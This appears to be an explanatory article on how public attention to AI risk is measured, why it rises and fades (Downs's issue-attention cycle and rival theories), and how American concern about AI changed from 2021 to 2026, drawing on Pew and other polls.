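# Public attention to AI risk: how it rises, polarizes and fades

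## What attention, concern and polarization mean and how they are measured

Public attention to AI risk is the notice that people and the news media give to the harms they expect from artificial intelligence (AI). Attention to a public problem tends to surge and then fade, whether or not anyone has solved it. An issue can also turn partisan, as climate change did in the United States, where supporters of one party came to treat it as their cause and many supporters of the other came to distrust it. People who want safety rules for AI therefore need to know which messages build support that lasts after news coverage declines and that holds among supporters of both parties. Most of the evidence is American, and findings that depend on a two-party system may not apply in other countries.

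AI risk covers any harm that people expect from AI. Some people fear for their jobs or their children. In the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), pollsters asked voters whether AI would reduce job opportunities and whether it would expose young people to harmful content. Others worry about privacy, meaning what companies and governments will do with personal data. Others worry about misuse. Pollsters in Massachusetts asked voters about chemical, biological and nuclear harms and large-scale cyberattacks, according to GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). Loss of control is the fear that AI systems will take over decisions and people will be unable to take them back. Catastrophic risk is narrower than AI risk and means the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Most polls count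 both a parent worried about a child's chatbot and a scientist worried about extinction as "concerned about AI", though the two may want quite different laws.

### Attention, concern, salience and policy support

Attention is how much people and the media look at an issue. Concern is the share of people who say the issue worries them when a pollster brings it up. Salience is how high the issue ranks against all the others, and policy support is the share of people who favor a particular rule. The four can come apart completely. Suppose a pollster puts these questions to 1,000 adults (the figures are invented):

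| Question | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much have you heard about AI? | Attention | 90% "a lot" or "a little" |
| How worried are you about harm from AI? | Concern | 70% "very" or "somewhat" |
| What is the most important problem facing the country? (in your own words) | Salience | 1% name AI |
| Should companies have to pass safety tests before they release powerful AI? | Policy support | 75% "yes" |

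These answers are consistent because each of the 700 people who worry about AI can name only one top problem, and nearly all of them worry more about prices, healthcare or crime. AI's salience on this measure would be zero even if it were every respondent's second-biggest worry. A politician who reads only the second row will expect voters to punish inaction on AI, but the third row suggests that very few would.

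In polls, AI can rank low among issues even when many people worry about its effects. Early in 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), while 79% of Americans worried that the government had no plan for AI job losses.

### Asking for the most important problem

Pollsters usually measure salience with an open question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Its great advantage is that people answer in their own words, without the pollster suggesting an answer, but its faults took longer to become clear.

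One is that the answers mix two different things. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separated how much a person cares about an issue from how far conditions fall short of what that person wants. In a simple version of his model, an issue's strength for one person is

*b* × |*S* − *Q*|

where *b* is the weight the person gives the issue, *S* is what the person wants and *Q* is what the person is getting. The person names whichever issue has the largest product. Take an invented tenant who gives housing costs a weight of 0.4 and AI a weight of 0.1. Rents are 5 points away from what she wants, and AI policy is 8 points away. Housing scores 2.0 and AI scores 0.8, so she names housing. Now let rents fall until the distance is 1 point. Housing drops to 0.4 and she names AI (assuming nothing else scores higher), although neither AI nor her opinion of it has changed.

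So AI's share of answers can rise because other problems have eased, and a recession or a war can lower it even if people worry about AI as much as before. Changing the word "problem" to "issue" does not help much. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that the two wordings draw very similar answers, and concluded that a good measure of importance was still missing.

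The standard question also leads people to think about their own country and the present day, which matters a good deal for a danger that is worldwide and mostly in the future. In 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly gave 906 American adults one of four versions of the question (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011). With the traditional wording, 1% named global warming or the environment and 49% named the economy or unemployment. The environment's share rose to 7% when the question was about the world today and to 14% when it was about the world in the future. The last version asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future "if nothing is done to stop it." With that wording, 25% named the environment, more than any other problem, and 10% named the economy. A telephone survey found a similar contrast for the environment, 2% against 21%.

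Catastrophic risk from AI resembles global warming in this respect, so its salience probably also depends on how the question is worded. Which wording is more accurate depends on the purpose of the survey. The traditional question better shows what voters want candidates to deal with this year. However, Yeager and colleagues found that 76% of respondents wanted the federal government to put "a great deal" or "a lot" of effort into the world's future problems, although this was a closed question and respondents gave up nothing by answering that way.

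Many people also leave open questions blank. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) asked a random half of its sample to write down the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. The other half chose from a list. On the open version, 27% gave no usable answer, 4% wrote healthcare and 2% gave an answer coded as "Tech/AI." On the closed version, only 2% gave no answer and 19% chose healthcare. AI was not on the list, so anyone who cared about it most had to pick "other" and type it in. A closed list can therefore make a minor issue look important by including it, or hide it by leaving it out.

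Small shares are also imprecise. In the invented survey above, ten out of 1,000 people named AI. Chance alone could easily have made it five or fifteen, so a headline could report that salience had tripled when only ten more people had named AI.

### Closed questions, and what the wording does to them

Pollsters mostly measure concern with closed questions that they repeat year after year. The best-known American series on AI comes from Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organization, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned. If a question's wording and place in the questionnaire stay the same, its bias stays roughly the same too, so a change in the answers probably reflects a change in people's views. The percentage in any single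 poll is less reliable than the change between polls. "Daily life" also covers everything from search engines to job losses, so the series doesn't measure how many people have catastrophic risk in mind.

Many surveys on AI ask people whether they agree or disagree with statements, which invites acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with an assertion whatever its content. Work from 1999 by the psychologist Jon Krosnick, cited in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), put the effect at around 10%. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, the bias is stronger among less educated and less informed people, and it increases for everyone when an interviewer is present. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2023) showed that it makes false beliefs look more common than they are. It could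 also inflate measures of concern about AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) measured perceived risk partly with the statement "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity," so a respondent who agrees with everything would count as alarmed.

Pew Research Center recommends offering two opposing statements and letting people choose. That removes the tendency to say "yes," but the pollster still chooses the alternatives. In late 2025 Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), sponsored by a technology industry association, 71% of voters preferred "a single national development policy" to "50 individual states mandating their own development policies," with no option for the undecided. At about the same time, the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* asked about adding to a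 military spending bill a provision that would block states from regulating AI; 19% supported it and 57% opposed it. Both results can be right, but neither alone shows what the public wants, because a person may like the idea of one national policy and still object to Congress striking down state laws, particularly if no national policy exists to replace them.

Polling on California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have set safety requirements for developers of large AI models, gives a cruder example. Respondents in the *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo* (2024) read about "burdensome regulations" driving companies and jobs out of the state. The American Prospect reported that the question also warned of small startups paying tens of millions of dollars in fines. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The head of a polling group that backed the bill then wrote new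 questions with a skeptic of AI regulation. In the resulting survey, AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, more than six in ten voters favored the bill. People who know little about a bill have to rely mostly on the pollster's description of it.

Earlier questions also affect answers to later ones. In December 2008, 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the country when Pew Research Center had just asked them about President George W. Bush, compared with 78% when it had not. According to the same guide, people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to mention it in an open one. A survey that asks for the most important problem after twenty questions about AI will therefore overstate AI's salience.

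### News counts and search volume

Researchers often measure public attention by counting news stories instead of surveying people. In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared the issues that got the most news coverage with the issues that about a hundred residents of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, called most important, and found a close match. Their study is the classic reason for treating news volume as a sign of salience. But it found a correlation in only one town, and editors also choose stories based on what readers care about.

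A news count measures what editors publish, whether or not anyone reads it. The count depends heavily on the search term. A search for "artificial intelligence" returns stories about product launches and share prices as well as reports of harm, while one for "AI safety" misses a story about a teenager and a chatbot if the reporter never used the phrase.

Search volume comes closer to measuring what people do unprompted. Google Trends, the usual source, gives an index from 0 to 100 in which 100 is the busiest moment of the chosen period, so one very busy week can make every other week look quiet. Search volume also doesn't show people's opinions, since someone who types "AI jobs" may be afraid of losing a job or hoping to get one.

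### Gaps between parties and disagreement within them

The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. Polarization is growth in that gap over time, so measuring it takes at least two surveys.

A growing gap does not have to mean that one side has turned against a policy. Here are invented figures for a rule that makes companies test AI systems before release:

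| | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 62% | 58% | 4 points |
| Third year | 86% | 61% | 25 points |

Support rose in both parties and both have a majority, but the gap is six times as wide. "Bipartisan support for AI testing grows" and "AI testing is polarizing" would both be accurate headlines. The majorities matter more for the rule's immediate prospects. The gap is a warning, because if supporting the rule comes to mark a person as a Democrat, Republican politicians will have a reason to oppose it. Real figures can also show majorities in both parties with a wide gap between them. Early in 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

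The partisan gap does not measure disagreement within parties. If each party splits evenly over a rule, the gap is zero even though the country is evenly divided. Among Trump voters in the Institute for Family Studies survey, 43% opposed blocking state AI laws, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure, so no position had a majority. Party averages also hide differences between groups within a party. Pew Research Center (2026) sorts Americans into nine groups by their political values, and in July 2026 approval of President Trump ranged from 89% in one right-leaning group to 34% in another. A message that seems to appeal to Republicans may appeal to only some of them.

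Partisan gaps from different pollsters are hard to compare, partly because pollsters sort people into parties differently. Independents made up a quarter of the voters in TechNet's poll but about 9% of the people in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey (115 of 1,330), presumably because Annenberg counted people who lean toward a party as members of it. A gap can also widen without anyone changing their mind about AI, if people who dislike regulation leave one party for the other.

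### Frames, party cues and focusing events

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. Advocates can present an AI testing rule as protecting children or as a check on powerful companies, and opponents can present it as helping China. A framing effect is the change in opinion that comes from hearing one frame rather than another, or none. Researchers measure it by showing different messages to randomly assigned groups.

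A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders or media to its supporters about the party's position on an issue. For example, when a president denounces a bill, many voters who have never read it learn what their side is expected to think of it.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. A nuclear accident is the classic example. For AI, it might be a cyberattack that cuts off a city's power. A slow decline in entry-level hiring could do more damage, but it happens too gradually to be front-page news on any particular day.

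## The issue-attention cycle and how attention fades

In his 1972 essay on pollution, "Up and Down with Ecology," the American economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of why attention to a problem fades before anyone has solved it. Americans' interest in the environment had grown much faster than the environment had changed, and Downs asked how long that interest would last. He argued that public alarm about most domestic "crises" reflects real conditions less than a regular cycle of growing interest followed by boredom. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints the core of his essay.

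### Downs's five stages

In the *pre-problem* stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but most people pay little attention. Downs thought conditions are usually far worse at this stage than when the public takes an interest, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. AI is probably an exception, because AI systems keep becoming more capable. If the experts are right about catastrophic risk, the risk will be greater when the public notices it than when the experts first warned of it.

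*Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm* often follow a dramatic series of events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967. People are suddenly frightened by the problem, but confident that with enough effort the country can solve it quickly without fundamentally changing society. Downs attributed this confidence to American optimism and to the pressure on politicians to claim that every problem has a solution. If an AI-assisted cyberattack cut off a city's power, Congress would probably schedule hearings within a week, and several senators would promise a law to stop it from ever happening again.

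The next stage is *realizing the cost of significant progress*. People learn that solving the problem would take a great deal of money and sacrifices by large groups of people, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit someone. Downs's example was driving, which causes traffic jams and smog but also lets millions of people go where they like. After the imagined cyberattack, the sacrifices might include slower releases of AI products and lower profits for companies whose shares are in many people's pension funds.

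The stage of *gradual decline of intense public interest* begins so smoothly that it is hard to say when. Some people get discouraged, some feel so threatened that they push the subject out of their minds, and others get bored. Most feel a mixture of these. By then another issue has usually reached the stage of alarmed discovery and has the advantage of being new.

In the *post-problem* stage, the issue gets less attention, with "spasmodic recurrences of interest." Any agencies and programs the government created during the surge nearly always survive. The Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty, still existed when Downs wrote, although its programs had far less money than they needed to reduce poverty decisively. Downs therefore expected a problem that had been through the cycle to get more attention on average than one the public had never discovered.

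Journalists help cause the decline. Downs thought they move to a new problem once they see that the old one is threatening many people and boring even more, according to *A visibilidade de desastres ecológicos no século XXI* (Fortunato and Penteado, 2018), a Brazilian review of his theory. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in Washington Monthly, saw the same thing in coverage of guns, where a shooting sets off a surge of news that then declines unless new events keep journalists interested. Hayes added that the media find it difficult to build a compelling story around consensus. This is awkward for anyone who wants AI safety to stay bipartisan, since a rule that both parties support may get less coverage than one they fight over.

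### Whether AI risk should go through the cycle

Downs did not expect every social problem to follow this course. He thought the ones that do usually share three features, and AI risk has some of them more clearly than others.

Most people suffer much less from such a problem than a minority does. Downs put the share who suffer at "usually less than 15 per cent" of the population, too few to keep everyone else's attention on it. The AI harms that people already experience mostly fit this description. Few workers at any one time lose a job to AI, and few parents have a child harmed by a chatbot. If job losses spread to a third of households, AI would become part of the state of the economy, which, according to the blog post, stays prominent in Gallup's most-important-problem polling while other issues come and go. Catastrophic risk fits less well because nobody suffers from a catastrophe before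 it happens. Until then there are no victims to remind everyone else of the risk, and afterward it would be too late for attention to help.

The problem also comes from arrangements that significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Downs pointed to car owners and the highway lobby, who benefited from a ban on spending fuel taxes on public transportation. AI fits this description closely. It has users who like the products, employers who hope to save on wages, and investors with a great deal of money at stake. They need not oppose safety rules in general, but each group has a reason to resist an expensive one.

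Finally, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. While television showed riots every night, people paid attention to their causes, and interest dropped sharply when the riots (or the coverage) stopped. AI is more exciting than poor public transportation, but the excitement can be about its products rather than its risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp increase in news coverage of AI, but coverage of its risks does not have to grow at the same rate. According to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Nguyen found that 47% of articles centered on AI explicitly addressed risks, but that mentions of risk decreased toward the end of the data, in 2020–2021. These data predate ChatGPT and may not describe later coverage, but they show that the amount of coverage a technology gets is a poor measure of how much its dangers are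 covered.

Downs also gave five reasons, listed by Fortunato and Penteado, why the environment would hold attention longer than most issues. Pollution was visible, it threatened nearly everyone, and people could blame it on a few rich and powerful villains. An industry had developed that made money from cleaning it up. And "improving the environment" was such a vague goal that almost anybody could claim to be doing it. AI companies are as easy to blame, "AI safety" is at least as vague, and the threat to jobs could reach most of the population. But nobody can see catastrophic risk, and the AI safety industry is small compared with the industry that builds AI.

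Taken at face value, these criteria suggest that AI risk will go through the cycle more slowly than most issues, but not that it will escape it. It may go through several times, since jobs, children and catastrophe can each cause a separate surge of attention. Downs thought that even the environment would end up in limbo, and that Americans in 1972 were already considering what solving the problem would require of them.

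### What remains after the peak

Downs relied on his own impressions rather than measurements of attention. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the pattern in the structure of the US federal government. They recorded 2,071 events from March 1933 to July 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organization. They sorted the events by policy area and decade, and took a burst of events as a sign that the government was paying attention.

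Almost every area had a clear peak decade. The environment had the most concentrated one, with 67% of its activity in the 1970s, although that means 22 events out of only 33. Five of the areas illustrate the range:

| Policy area | 1933–39 | 1940s | 1950s | 1960s | 1970 to mid-1982 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | 13 | 250 | 81 | 29 | 38 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 16 | 32 | 13 | 20 | 16 |
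| Welfare | 11 | 10 | 7 | 35 | 25 |
| Transportation | 20 | 19 | 20 | 37 | 22 |
| Environment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 22 |

The data run from the 1930s to the 1970s, so areas that peaked in either of those decades can't be compared before and after their peak. Among the remaining areas, Peters and Hogwood picked out five (defense, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation) in which activity was markedly higher after the peak decade than before it, by 66% on average. They called the cycle asymmetric because activity fell after the peak but not back to its earlier level. Defense, for example, rose from 13 events to 250 and then never dropped below 29.

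They also explained why an issue is easier to reopen than to open. Before the government has done anything, advocates have to show that the problem is the government's business at all. Once an agency exists, nobody needs to argue that point again. The agency has employees who want to keep their jobs, and the people it serves would lose real benefits if it closed, where before they could only hope for benefits. (How laws and agencies survive after attention has gone is a subject of its own.)

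The average of 66% hides variation between areas. Transportation had 20 events in the decade before its peak and 22 after it, but the later count covers twelve and a half years, so the yearly rate fell. Housing peaked in the 1940s and then returned to about 16 events a decade, the same as before. It is not among the five areas behind the 66%, so the average covers only areas where activity had clearly risen. The paper includes education among the areas that had peaked by the 1960s, although its own count puts education's busiest period in the 1970s. The federal government as a whole also reorganized itself more in the 1970s than in the 1950s, with 509 events against 293, which would make activity look persistent in any area that peaked in between. The data support Downs's claim for several areas, but they do not show that every surge of attention leaves a permanent gain.

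Not all activity helps, and a count of events doesn't distinguish creating an agency from closing one. Of the 22 environmental events in the 1970s, six created an organization and five replaced one, so the other eleven were presumably abolitions.

Peters and Hogwood compared organizational activity in government with public opinion, using 79 Gallup polls that asked people to name the most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, organizational activity peaked in the same decade as salience. In four, including the environment, it peaked in the following decade. Welfare was the only area where it peaked first. Decades are a crude unit, since two peaks in the same decade could be nine years apart, and the comparison cannot show that opinion caused the government to act. Still, the order is roughly what advocates would hope for.

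Peters and Hogwood found a serious gap in Downs's account, which never makes clear whether people realize the cost before or after the government acts. If they realize it before, the surge in attention may end without producing any policy. If Congress has already passed a law, the complaints about cost begin after an agency has started work, and opponents have to undo an existing policy. For AI policy, this timing could matter more than the height of the surge. A moderately worried public with a bill ready for a vote might get more than a terrified public whose representatives have not begun to write one.

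### Rival accounts of attention

Downs explained an issue's decline mostly by what people learn about it. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk put more emphasis on competition from other issues. In a 1988 paper they treated public attention as a scarce resource and described newspapers, legislatures and other places of public debate as arenas with limited "carrying capacities." A newspaper has only so many pages and a committee only so many days for hearings. Problems, and the people who promote them, compete for the space. An issue that succeeds in one arena is more likely to succeed in others, as when a front-page story leads to a hearing and the hearing leads to more stories. The limits on space, the competition and the need for constant drama eventually stop this growth in attention.

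*Celebrity status*, a blog post, quotes a summary of the resulting hierarchy, in which a few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some public attention because professionals and activists keep working on them, and most stay on the margins. On this view, a war or a recession can displace AI risk even if no one has decided that safety rules cost too much. If Downs is right, advocates should prepare people for the cost early, so that it doesn't shock them. If competition for attention matters more, they should instead keep new and dramatic material ready for a week when little else is happening.

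Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, were more interested in policy. In their 1993 theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy on most subjects barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal in a short time. Congress and the president can deal with only a few subjects at once, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists in agencies, committees and industry. These specialists usually share a favorable image of their work, and they respond to small complaints with small adjustments. Sometimes critics change that image, or take the subject to a court or a committee where the specialists have less influence. Each success attracts more critics, and the old arrangement can collapse quickly. A new stable arrangement then replaces it.

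American nuclear power, one of their main cases, went through two such periods. Enthusiasm after the Second World War produced institutions to promote it, and a later wave of criticism broke them up. So attention can rise from enthusiasm for a technology or from criticism of it, and the two may leave very different institutions behind. AI attracts both at once. A surge of interest that began with an impressive product might well produce subsidies and an agency for promoting AI, but no safety rules.

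The theories differ in what they predict after attention peaks. Downs expects attention to decline a long way, though not to its old level. Baumgartner and Jones expect that a short burst of attention can settle policy for decades, regardless of whether the attention lasts. In 2012 Diane Holt and Ralf Barkemeyer compared the two patterns in news coverage and found both. Coverage of climate change went through a series of cycles, while coverage of sustainable development rose in steps and did not return to its earlier low levels.

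In a 2015 review, Kuhika Gupta and Hank Jenkins-Smith reported other critics' complaints that Downs had proposed too many stages, neglected how new institutions keep attention alive, and ignored the links between issues. Downs did mention institutions and links, but only briefly. Links could matter a great deal for AI. For instance, an existing campaign to protect children online can add to concern about chatbots, and a debate about competition with China can draw attention away from safety.

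Michael Howlett, a Canadian political scientist, objected that empirical studies had found no evidence of Downs's cycles. Fortunato and Penteado think he was mistaken and cite McComas and Shanahan (1999), who confirmed the cycle in fifteen years of climate coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. McComas and Shanahan also thought that Downs had overlooked the stories journalists construct. But coverage of nearly every news subject rises and falls, so finding that pattern is only weak support for Downs. His distinctive claim is that interest falls *because* people discover the cost of solving the problem. To test it, researchers would have to measure what people believe about the cost, not just count articles, and see whether those beliefs change before interest does.

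The cycle also assumes that the whole public gains and loses interest together, and it leaves out political parties. Yet *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, drawing on earlier political science, says an issue becomes politicized when there are opposing positions on it, the media cover it heavily, and the public considers it relevant. A surge of attention meets the second condition and probably the third. Some issues may therefore move from the stage of alarmed discovery into a fight between parties while interest is still high, and never reach the boredom Downs describes.

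### The finite pool of worry

Problems may also compete within a person's mind. The psychologist Elke Weber developed the hypothesis of a *finite pool of worry*, in which people's capacity for worry is limited, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. A related hypothesis, the *finite pool of attention*, applies this limit only to attention. During a war or an epidemic, the first hypothesis predicts that people will tell pollsters they are less worried about AI, while the second predicts that they will read and talk about AI less but report being just as worried.

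COVID-19 gave researchers an unusually good chance to test whether a new threat reduces worry about other threats or only attention to them, because it became a major worry almost everywhere within a few weeks. In *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) tracked attention and worry in cities in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to the virus and worry about it increased, attention to climate change and terrorism decreased, but worry about them did not.

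A British survey had a similar result. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had diminished, and respondents even considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. A change in who answered cannot explain the result, because the same people took part both times. With only two dates, the survey could still have missed a dip in March or April 2020, when the first wave was at its most frightening.

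Other evidence supports the idea of a finite pool. The political scientist Oleg Smirnov compared Twitter discussion of climate change in 2020 and 2021 with 2019, before the pandemic. TBR News Media's *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says* reported the result as a fall in concern. But tweets measure what people talk about, so the study is better evidence about attention than about worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of research on young people, cites some evidence that worry itself fell during the pandemic and armed conflicts, but describes the overall evidence for the finite pool as mixed.

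Much of the disagreement disappears if people's capacity for attention is more limited than their capacity for worry. That would also fit the gap between salience and concern in polls.

Concern about AI may prove less durable than concern about climate change, though. By 2020 many British people had heard about climate change for decades, and Evensen and colleagues suggested that it had become a fixed concern. Many people have formed their views on AI more recently, and perhaps hold them more loosely. If concern about AI does follow the same pattern as climate change, people will still worry during a quiet year in the news, but fewer of them will raise the subject with each other or with their representatives.

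### A curve for fading attention

None of these accounts covers how fast attention fades. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) describes a model of *collective memory* that Cristian Candia and colleagues proposed in 2019, a formula for how people forget cultural products such as songs and scientific papers. In this model, attention falls steeply at first and much more slowly later because it comes from both *communicative memory*, which people keep alive by talking, and *cultural memory*, which they keep in records such as books, films and archives. Talk dies away quickly, but some of it leads people to make records, which keep attracting a little attention for a long time.

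Call the attention from talk *u* and the attention from records *v*. In each short period, talk loses a share *p* that simply fades and a share *r* that passes into records. Records gain what talk passes to them and lose a share *q* of their own. As equations:

d*u*/d*t* = −(*p* + *r*)*u*

d*v*/d*t* = *ru* − *qv*

At the start all the attention comes from talk, so *u* is *N* and *v* is zero. Solving the equations and adding *u* to *v* gives total attention:

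*S*(*t*) = *N*/(*p* + *r* − *q*) × [(*p* − *q*)e^(−(*p* + *r*)*t*) + *r*e^(−*qt*)]

Here *S*(*t*) is the attention left at time *t*, *N* is the attention at the peak, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The term with (*p* + *r*) shrinks fast and produces the steep drop, while the term with *q* shrinks slowly and produces the long tail.

Take an invented AI scandal that gets 100 news stories a week at its peak. Let *p* be 0.5, *r* be 0.1 and *q* be 0.02 per week. The formula then gives these figures, rounded to whole stories:

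| Weeks after the peak | From talk | From records | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 55 | 7 | 62 |
| 4 | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| 10 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 26 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 52 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Coverage of the scandal falls by more than three-quarters in the first four weeks. It then falls by only nine more stories over the next six weeks, and by only four over the sixteen weeks after that. Anyone looking only at the first month would expect the scandal to disappear by summer, while the later months alone would make coverage seem fairly steady.

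Candia and colleagues fitted the curve to citations of about 485,000 physics papers and 1.7 million US patents, and to the online popularity of songs, films and athletes' biographies. It generally described these data better than the simpler curves earlier researchers had used. They did not fit it to political issues, so applying it to AI risk is an analogy. The time scale also differs, since the phase of talk in their data lasted about five or six years for songs and 20 to 30 years for athletes. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* argues that a model of such slow, yearly changes would not apply to day-to-day attention. A scandal that fades over weeks is closer to the daily case.

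Some of the model's assumptions also don't hold in politics. A song comes out only once, but a second cyberattack would raise attention again. The model also leaves out rival issues and opponents who want the subject to go away. It has attention falling toward zero, while Downs and several of the policy areas that Peters and Hogwood studied suggest that attention settles above its old level.

The most useful part of the analogy is *r*, the rate at which talk turns into something that lasts. If *r* were 0.2 instead of 0.1 in the invented scandal, the same peak would leave 17 weekly stories after half a year instead of 10. For a political issue, the equivalent of a record might be an official inquiry or an annual report that an agency must publish even if no one asks for it. Advocates usually cannot choose when a focusing event happens or how big it is, but they can have some influence over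 what lasting records people create while attention is high.

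## Attention to AI risk from 2021 to 2026

Americans became much more worried about AI between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, and the national level of worry has hardly changed since. News coverage of AI risk kept growing, at least in the only American newspaper whose coverage has been counted up to 2025. Almost nobody called AI the country's most important problem.

### One jump in concern

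Pew Research Center has now put its question about excitement and concern to American adults six times. The dates come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026):

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
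| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 14-point rise in 2023 is the only large change in the series. Later readings stay between 50% and 52%, and the margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points, so those movements could easily be chance. The 2021 question was longer and described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, so the first two rows are hard to compare strictly. The 2023 rise, however, came between two surveys with the same wording.

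Most of the rise in concern about AI in 2023 came from the large group of Americans who had been ambivalent. The share with mixed feelings fell ten points. Only 15% had been mainly excited before the rise, and that share fell five points. These are net figures, so some people may have gone from excited to mixed feelings while others went from mixed feelings to concern.

The question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now gives the same answer both times. A flat line therefore shows little net movement between the answers, but people who were already worried may have become more so.

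### Young and middle-aged adults moved in opposite directions

The flat national figure also hides large changes by age. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, broke down the share who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
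| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group in 2023. It then rose another 13 points among adults under 30, a majority of whom were worried for the first time in 2026, but fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. The decline has received less attention. Although each age group is a much smaller sample than the whole, chance is an unlikely explanation for the decline because concern fell in three consecutive surveys.

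Jobs are the obvious suspect for the rise among the young. Pew Research Center asked in 2024 and again in 2026 whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share expecting fewer rose from 64% to 71%, while general concern over the same two years went from 51% to 52%. By age, the two questions moved like this:

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 to 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 to 2026 |
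| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 61% to 73% (up 12) | 39% to 55% (up 16) |
| 30–49 | 66% to 74% (up 8) | 47% to 51% (up 4) |
| 65 and over | 58% to 63% (up 5) | 59% to 59% (no change) |
| 50–64 | 69% to 72% (up 3) | 56% to 47% (down 9) |

The more a group came to expect job losses, the more its concern grew. This suggests a link, but four age groups are very few data points, and a third factor, such as the news that young people see, could have affected both answers. Jobs are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nearly three-quarters of people aged 50 to 64 expect AI to reduce employment, yet they have become less concerned about AI, perhaps because many will have retired well before the 20 years are up.

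Many more people expect job losses somewhere in the country than fear losing their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. This fear is therefore growing too, but from a low level. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that worry about AI's effect on the environment has also grown. People's reasons for worrying about AI therefore seem to be changing, even while the share who worry stays the same.

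### Eleven people a day

Pew Research Center's surveys are about a year apart, which is too long a gap to match a change in opinion to an event. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports on a survey that runs daily. Since April 18, 2024, an automated system has recruited 11 American adults a day from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." Jones, a sociologist, pays for the survey himself and chose 11 because that was what he could afford. By May 31, 2026, he had answers from 8,551 people.

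Answers range from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Support averaged 0.99, or roughly "somewhat agree," over the first 30 daily estimates and 0.46 over the last 30. Jones fitted two straight lines that meet at a turning point and estimated its date from the data. Support rose by about 0.41 points a year on the first line, then fell by about 0.98 points a year on the second. If it began near 1.0, it would have peaked at about 1.4, so comparing the first month with the last understates the fall from the peak.

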